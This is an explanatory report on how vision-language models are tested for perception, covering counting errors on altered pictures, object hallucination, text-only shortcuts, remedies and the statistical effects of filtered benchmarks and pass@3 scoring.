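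Sixteen models chose among four answers for each picture. They averaged 91.6% accuracy on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures. They gave the familiar count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the familiar count. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors more evenly. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the alterations are easy to see. Each human answer was a majority vote of 25 people, though, and a single person would probably do slightly worse.

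Accuracy on the original pictures hardly predicted accuracy on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the originals (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered pictures right, fewer than two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the familiar count for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This could be a problem in inspection work, where the task is often to notice that something is missing.

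Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the questions about these pairs made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the familiar answer. Naming the subject in the question can still strengthen the effect. In Vo and colleagues' tests, doing so lowered the accuracy of o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by an average of 4.75 points.

Larger models know more facts, which might make them more prone to this error but evidently doesn't have to. Vo and colleagues found that larger models made the error more often in two families of open models. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 67.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-weight version 52.6%. But in most of the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the familiar count less often.

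### Questions about absent objects

Object hallucination means reporting an object that is not in the picture. A model shown a laid table may report a missing fork because laid tables usually have one. POPE, one of the tests in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), measures this with yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs. Half of the questions are about absent objects, which in the hardest version are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Hallucination is the weakest category on PerceptionBench.

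A wrong "yes" may come from a prior about what the picture should show, or from many models' tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. POPE reduces this problem by splitting its questions equally between the two answers, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. The yes-or-no questions in VLMBias lack this protection. When Vo and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models scored 100% on the original pictures, where the answer was always "yes", and 25.1% on the altered ones, where it was always "no". A habit of answering "yes" would also produce this pattern. The counting results are better evidence of a prior, and Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions for this reason.

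*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses Shapley values to measure how much the prior influences individual answers. This method removes parts of the input in many combinations and credits each part with the average change it makes to the output. If the words receive nearly all the credit, the picture hardly affected the answer.

### Tests that models can pass without the picture

The simplest check is to ask the question without the image. The Decoder reports a study that did this with Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six established tests, three of general visual understanding and three of medical images. Without any images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They could use general knowledge, patterns in the wording and clues in the answer options. Saxena and colleagues' results on MMMU-Pro are consistent with this.

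A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them has kept 75% of its accuracy, but some of that could come from guessing. If each question has four options, guessing would give 25%, which is 31% of the original score. The check is also better evidence about the test than about the model, because a model may answer a question from the text alone and still read the picture correctly when it has one. But a high score on a test that can be answered largely from text is weak evidence of good vision, and a gain of a few points may come entirely from better knowledge.

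### Right answers that contain perception errors

A right answer doesn't prove that a model read the picture correctly, even when the question requires the picture. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) tested models on 150 visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Kanade and Ganu also marked by hand the errors in the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that solved the most puzzles. The reasoning contained a perception error in 29.0% of its correct answers and was free of errors of any kind in only 54.8%.

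The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. According to the first version of *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025), Claude solved 41% of the puzzles, or about 62, so the 29.0% corresponds to about 18 answers. Some of the errors may also come from the written description rather than the perception, as seems to have happened with the newer models on the VRIQ puzzles.

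A model can misread a picture and still answer correctly if the misread detail doesn't matter, two mistakes cancel out, or the answer options rule out everything else. Lucky guesses can also raise accuracy a lot. When Kanade and Ganu turned an open question about counting shapes into a multiple-choice one, accuracy rose from 23.19% to 41.80%. They take this as a sign that models rely on cues in the task. If there were four options, a model that knew 23.19% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 42.4%, so guessing alone could explain the rise.

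The main test measures perception directly, with 2,612 questions about shapes, letters, colours and positions in computer-generated images. Fifteen people averaged 95.83% accuracy. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged about 54.5% across the 2D and 3D tasks. Fine-tuning a model on similar questions added only about 11% to its accuracy.

### What the remedies achieve

Most remedies try to weaken the prior or improve the evidence. The table gives the average change in accuracy on altered pictures, in percentage points:

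| Remedy | Test | Models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to double-check | VLMBias | 5 | +2.7 |
| Remove the background | VLMBias | 5 | +21.1 |
| Warn that pictures may be altered | CounterCount | 16 | +4.3 |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | CounterCount | 16 | +4.3 |
| Let the model reason first | CounterCount | 4 | +3.8 |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | CounterCount | 14 | +3.3 |

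Removing the background had by far the largest effect, lowering the share of familiar answers by 40.6 points. Only about half of the answers that changed became correct, and the rest were wrong in other ways. Poor counting must therefore explain part of the failure on VLMBias, alongside the prior.

Attention is how a language model weights different parts of its input. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models attended more to the relevant parts when they answered correctly, 35.2% more in one Qwen model. They then increased the weight on those parts directly. If a cat's tail receives 10% of the attention and its weight triples, its share becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Answers improved modestly, which suggests that the models had been underusing evidence they already had. The gain is close to the best this method could do, because the researchers marked the right regions by hand and chose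 the best of 12 settings for each model. More attention isn't always enough. In one of Vo and colleagues' examples, a Qwen model attended to all five circles of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

Making a model locate each item works better on some subjects. Moondream, which has 2 billion weights, can mark every leg with a point, and a program counts the points. It scored 74.4% on the altered animals, while the five much larger models scored 2.1%, but it scored 0% on the patterned grids. Telling the larger models to locate each leg before counting raised their score from 2.1% to 2.8%.

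Tools that crop and enlarge the picture help only if the model uses them. With such tools, o4-mini's accuracy on VLMBias rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, because it used them on just 30% of the questions. On those questions it scored 51.6%, although it may have chosen easier ones. *BaseRSI* (2026) describes a case in which a model received the closer view automatically. When it saw the legs of a three-legged bird through 280 image tokens (the units in which it receives a picture) instead of 16, it answered "three" in every run. A single picture can't show how general this is, but the result is what one would expect from the dog example when the evidence improves and the prior stays the same.

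### Scores and dates

On VLMBias, the best of the first five models tested scored 20.25% in 2025, and GPT-5 reached 30.72% later that year. The only human score is for the pictures of altered animals, where people gave the correct count 93.75% of the time after looking for two seconds. On the same pictures, GPT-4.1 scored 9.52%, GPT-5 4.76% and Moondream 74.36%. Moondream's score closes 77% of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people, but Moondream is a specialised model from the same period, so this comparison can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of progress.

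CounterCount reports the newest scores, in a version revised in or after September 2026. The 16 models averaged 49.5% on altered pictures and the best scored 64.6%, while people scored 97.5%. The models answered without reasoning first, and none was a Gemini model, so the best current systems may do better. There is no earlier score on the same pictures, so we can't tell how much of the gap has closed.

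On *Do You See Me*, published in its final form in March 2026, the best model scored about 54.5% and people scored 95.83%.

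## Tests built from the failures of the newest models

Most of the tests described so far began with a weakness that researchers already suspected, such as trouble with overlapping shapes or five-legged dogs, so they reveal little about failures nobody has thought of. In 2026, three groups searched for remaining failures by analysing recent mistakes, asking people for questions that models get wrong, or discarding questions that models already answer correctly. The best scores on the resulting tests are low, but they depend heavily on how the researchers chose the questions and counted the answers.

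### Ten abilities behind the errors on 42 benchmarks

A model that gives the wrong answer about a chart may have misread an axis, made an arithmetic mistake or lacked a fact. In *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the first error in leading models' responses on 42 existing benchmarks. If a model read a bar as 60 instead of 40 and then subtracted correctly, the failure would count as a perception error. They grouped the perception errors under ten basic abilities and assembled 3,000 short-answer questions, each requiring only one of those abilities.

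None of the 16 models tested in July 2026 reached 60%, and models with similar totals often had very different strengths. Qwen3.8-Max scored 63.5% a week later, although different test settings could account for a difference of a few points.

The method relies on what models write, so some errors that look perceptual may have arisen only when the model described the picture in words, as seems to have happened on the VRIQ puzzles.

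### Questions from students

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate AI course in Lausanne for questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots failed. The students submitted about 287 in October 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that were too easy for models or too hard for people, which left 235.

They ran 38 models on the questions, but only 43 questions ask a model to look at a picture and answer in words. The others contain no picture or ask the model to draw one. The table gives results in percent for the 43 picture questions, which each model tried four times:

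| Model | Average accuracy | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 | 76.7 |

With so few questions, each average has a standard error of six to seven points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-5 is too large for that.

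GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available when the students wrote their questions. Both still answered more than a third correctly on average, and GPT-5 answered about half correctly in at least one attempt. Some of the failures the students recorded were probably chance errors that a second try would have corrected, or mistakes peculiar to one model. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the students mostly targeted two models, so the collection may overstate those models' weaknesses and miss other kinds of failure.

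Counting objects in pictures was among the hardest tasks. The best model scored 57.1% on the 21 counting questions, and many models scored only 30% to 40%.

### HumanSightBench's five checks

A hard question doesn't reveal a blind spot if people can't answer it either. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published in November by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance, put every question through five checks:

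- **Clarity.** The wording has to settle what counts, for example whether to include objects that the edge of the picture cuts off.
- **One answer.** Reviewers reject a question if more than one answer is defensible.
- **Visual evidence.** The picture alone has to justify the answer, without specialist knowledge or unsupported assumptions.
- **Human solvability.** Three adults who haven't seen any model's answers must each give the right one within 60 seconds. They may zoom in but not edit the picture.
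- **No shortcut through the text.** Nobody should be able to work out the answer from the question alone.

If the three reviewers disagree, the researchers look for the reason. They rewrite or drop unclear questions, but keep a question that one reviewer got wrong by accident if a further review confirms the answer.

These checks don't show that people would score 100%. Suppose nine people in ten can answer a question. It has a 73% chance of getting past three reviewers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but one new person in ten will still get it wrong. Su and colleagues report no overall human score for this test.

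After the five checks, a final step removes questions that current models already solve, leaving 2,876 questions on 21 abilities. About 71% of these questions concern text in pictures, charts or shapes.

The table shows some of the results for two OpenAI models. A question counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of three tries.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
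|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0 | 84.0 |
| Recognising grids | 81 | 54.3 | 92.6 |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| Recognising the content of text | 137 | 16.8 | 45.3 |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7 | 27.5 |
| All questions | 2,876 | 37.2 | 65.6 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models and the highest counting score. Qwen3.8-Max was second overall, with 63.9%. In an earlier round of tests, 62% of the counting questions were missed by all eight models on every try, compared with 16% of all questions.

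One question requires counting the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra's answers were 56, 78 and 121. This question is a strange choice for a test of easy questions, because a reviewer would have to count almost two rings a second to finish within a minute, unless the arrangement makes counting easier.

Other failures seem to come from the same language priors that led models to miscount dog legs. A speech bubble in one picture contains the meaningless word "cirto", but four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries.

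### How discarding solved questions lowers the score

Suppose researchers write 10,000 questions that are easy for people and screen them with a few older models. All of these models solve the same 9,000, so the researchers discard those questions and publish the other 1,000 as a test. A newer model can solve all the discarded questions and 500 of the published ones. It scores 50% on the test, although it can solve 95% of the original questions.

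If its successor can solve 98% of the full pool, it gets 800 of the 1,000 published questions right, and the score rises from 50% to 80%. A three-point gain on the full pool becomes a 30-point gain on the test, so filtering exaggerates the pace of progress as well as the size of the weakness.

The strictness of the screening matters too. If the researchers had discarded 9,400 questions that the 95% model can solve, that model would get 100 of the remaining 600 right, a score of 17%. If a model can solve everything that the researchers removed, its accuracy on the full pool is

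accuracy on the pool = r + (1 − r) × test score

where r is the share of questions removed. GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% would correspond to 82.8% of the pool if screening had removed half of the questions, and to 96.6% if it had removed nine tenths. Nobody outside the project can tell which is closer, because Su and colleagues don't state how many questions they removed, which models they used or how often a model had to succeed.

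Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If 100 of the 10,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, models that answer them correctly appear to fail, so nearly all 100 remain after screening. They are 1% of the pool but almost 10% of the published test. Three independent reviewers are a good defence against this, since all three would have to make the same mistake. But a language model then marks the answers, and Su and colleagues provide no human check of its marking.

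### What a filtered score can show

GPT-6 Astra failed three times in a row on each of roughly 990 questions that passed the human checks. This is strong evidence that a leading model still fails on some pictures that ordinary people can read. The results by ability suggest where to look for more such pictures.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't show how often a user would encounter such failures. They also warn that a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding the question or from faulty reasoning, and that people could zoom in on the original pictures while some models received resized ones.

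Even the ranking is uncertain, because some of the tested models may also have been used for screening, which would put them at a disadvantage, as it did ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. This might explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored five points lower than the open model Kimi K2.6, but it can't be checked without the list of screening models.

### One set of answers, three scores

Models often give different answers when they try the same question again, so the score depends on how testers combine the tries. HumanSightBench uses pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right. Suppose a model tries 100 questions three times each and gets 40 right every time, 20 right twice, 10 right once and 30 wrong every time. Its pass@3 score is 70%, because it got 70 questions right at least once.

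| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three tries right (pass@3) | (40 + 20 + 10) / 100 | 70.0% |
| Average accuracy | (120 + 40 + 10) / 300 | 56.7% |
| All three tries right | 40 / 100 | 40.0% |

Average accuracy estimates how often a user who asks once will get the right answer. Pass@3 comes closer to measuring the model's best performance, and is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the three. Requiring all three answers to be right measures whether the model can repeat its success, which matters for software that runs without supervision.

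Pass@3 also rewards guessing. One HumanSightBench question asks in which of five directions a cartoon fox is looking. A model that guessed at random would have a 49% chance of being right at least once in three tries.

GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy on the questions that survived the screening is therefore at most 65.6%. The rule for people was stricter, because all three reviewers normally had to answer a question correctly before it could enter the test.

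The scoring rule can change how models rank. On the students' picture questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher average than Gemini 3 Flash, but Gemini 3 Flash solved three more of the 43 questions at least once.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has the strictest scoring rule, counting a task as solved only if the model is right on all three tries. Its 161 tasks use scientific images, and models may use image tools and run programs. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 tasks, or 64%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. Models got similar numbers of tasks right at least once, but the leaders were far more consistent. Gemini's 64% reflects a stricter standard than GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% on HumanSightBench, which required only one right answer per task.

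### When every essential detail has to be right

An answer can also be partly right. If a model describes a page of accounts and gets one digit wrong, the description may be useless, but its average score over all the details would hardly change. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores descriptions of 1,038 crowded or information-rich images with a rule that doesn't average out essential errors.

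Each image has about four essential details and six that models often get wrong. A language model checks the description against each one. If any essential detail is wrong or missing, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the share of the error-prone details that are right:

score = G × (error-prone details right / all error-prone details)

where G is 1 if every essential detail is right and 0 if not. Take an image with four essential and six error-prone details. A description with all four essential details and five of the others right scores 83%. One with three essential details and all six others right scores 0%, although both have nine of the ten details right.

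Even a small error rate per detail lowers the score considerably under this rule. If a model gets each essential detail right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right on only 81% of images. If it also gets 86% of the error-prone details right, its final score is about 70%.

The best of 25 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.07%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.88% and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.59%. Wei and colleagues found that models got most individual details right but much less often got all the essential ones right in the same image. The difference was smaller for stronger models.

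The low scores have a different cause from those on HumanSightBench. To write the reference descriptions, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 revise each other's drafts, discarded images on which the three couldn't agree, and had people check the rest. Discarding images probably removed some of the hardest ones. The test may also favour models related to the three that wrote the references, and the Seed and Gemini families did take the top places. The error-prone details come from models' mistakes, so the test is still partly built from failures. Using GPT-5.5 instead of the usual checking model raised scores by about six points but didn't change the order of the three models compared.

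### A lasting deficit or a shrinking remainder

Some researchers take low scores on such tests as a sign that models have a lasting weakness in perception, and analyses of individual errors give this view some support. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of the failures, most often because a model misjudged depth, while trouble operating the screen caused only 7.4%. Models even misread the results of their own actions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) examined wrong answers from 28 models on scientific problems. The largest category was a lack of visual precision, with a median share of 33.4%, followed by prior knowledge overriding the evidence, with 21.5%.

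However, the share of failures due to perception can grow while perception improves. If a model makes 60 perception errors and 40 reasoning errors, and its successor makes 30 and 10, perception's share rises from 60% to 75% even though the number of perception errors halves. In *TuringSpace*, Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 of 375 attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed 97. Most of the difference came from perception errors, which accounted for 39 of the 56 extra failures.

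A stronger argument for a lasting deficit is that the usual training may not address it. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) cites research in which training done after a model's main training improved reasoning more than perception. This suggests that perception may need dedicated visual training.

Such training seems to work. 杨 (2026), in *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准*, a Chinese news report, describes a Princeton test in which the viewer has to find which of four indoor pictures is from a different place. People got 83.3% right and the best model 39.7%, while most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on the task nearly doubled a model's accuracy on rooms it had never seen, but rewording the instructions hardly helped.

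The argument that the remaining blind spots are shrinking is based on how quickly new models solve questions that earlier ones failed. The best average on the students' picture questions rose by 29 points between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and BabyVision scores rose about as fast. GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher on HumanSightBench than GPT-5.6 Sol, though part of that gain may be an effect of the screening. Models have also matched people on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which doesn't use such screening and asks them to turn about 20 photographs of an apartment into a floor plan. Gemini 4 Carbon equals the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1.

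Most of this evidence favours the view that the remaining blind spots are shrinking. Repeated low scores on new tests are weak evidence of a lasting weakness, because researchers who keep discarding the questions models can already answer will get low scores whether or not models are improving. None of the three tests has existed long enough to show that a weakness lasts.

Counting is the most likely example of a more stubborn problem. GPT-6 Astra failed on 45% fewer HumanSightBench questions than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but on only 19% fewer of the counting questions. Counting results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.9% of HumanSightBench's counting questions, with three tries at each, but scored 82.4% on CountQA. It must struggle with particular kinds of counting, perhaps of large numbers of similar objects, and not with counting in general.

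Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by keeping a random sample of the questions they discard and testing each new model on both that sample and the questions they keep. They could then combine the results to estimate accuracy on the whole pool and see whether the remaining failures are becoming rarer.

### Scores and dates

On PerceptionBench, no model reached 60% in July 2026, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 63.5% in August.

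GPT-5, which was available when students wrote the questions in October 2025, averaged 37.8% on the picture questions in Blind-spots-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.9% in results published in July 2026. There is no human score, but humans could score at most 100%, so newer models have closed at least 47% of the gap between GPT-5 and humans.

On HumanSightBench, the best score in November 2026 was 65.6% overall and 27.5% on counting, with three tries per question. People answered every question when the questions were being selected, but this isn't a human baseline. On PerceptionRubrics, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.59% and the best model of 2026 scored 70.07%. Both scores come from the same 2026 comparison, which didn't include people.
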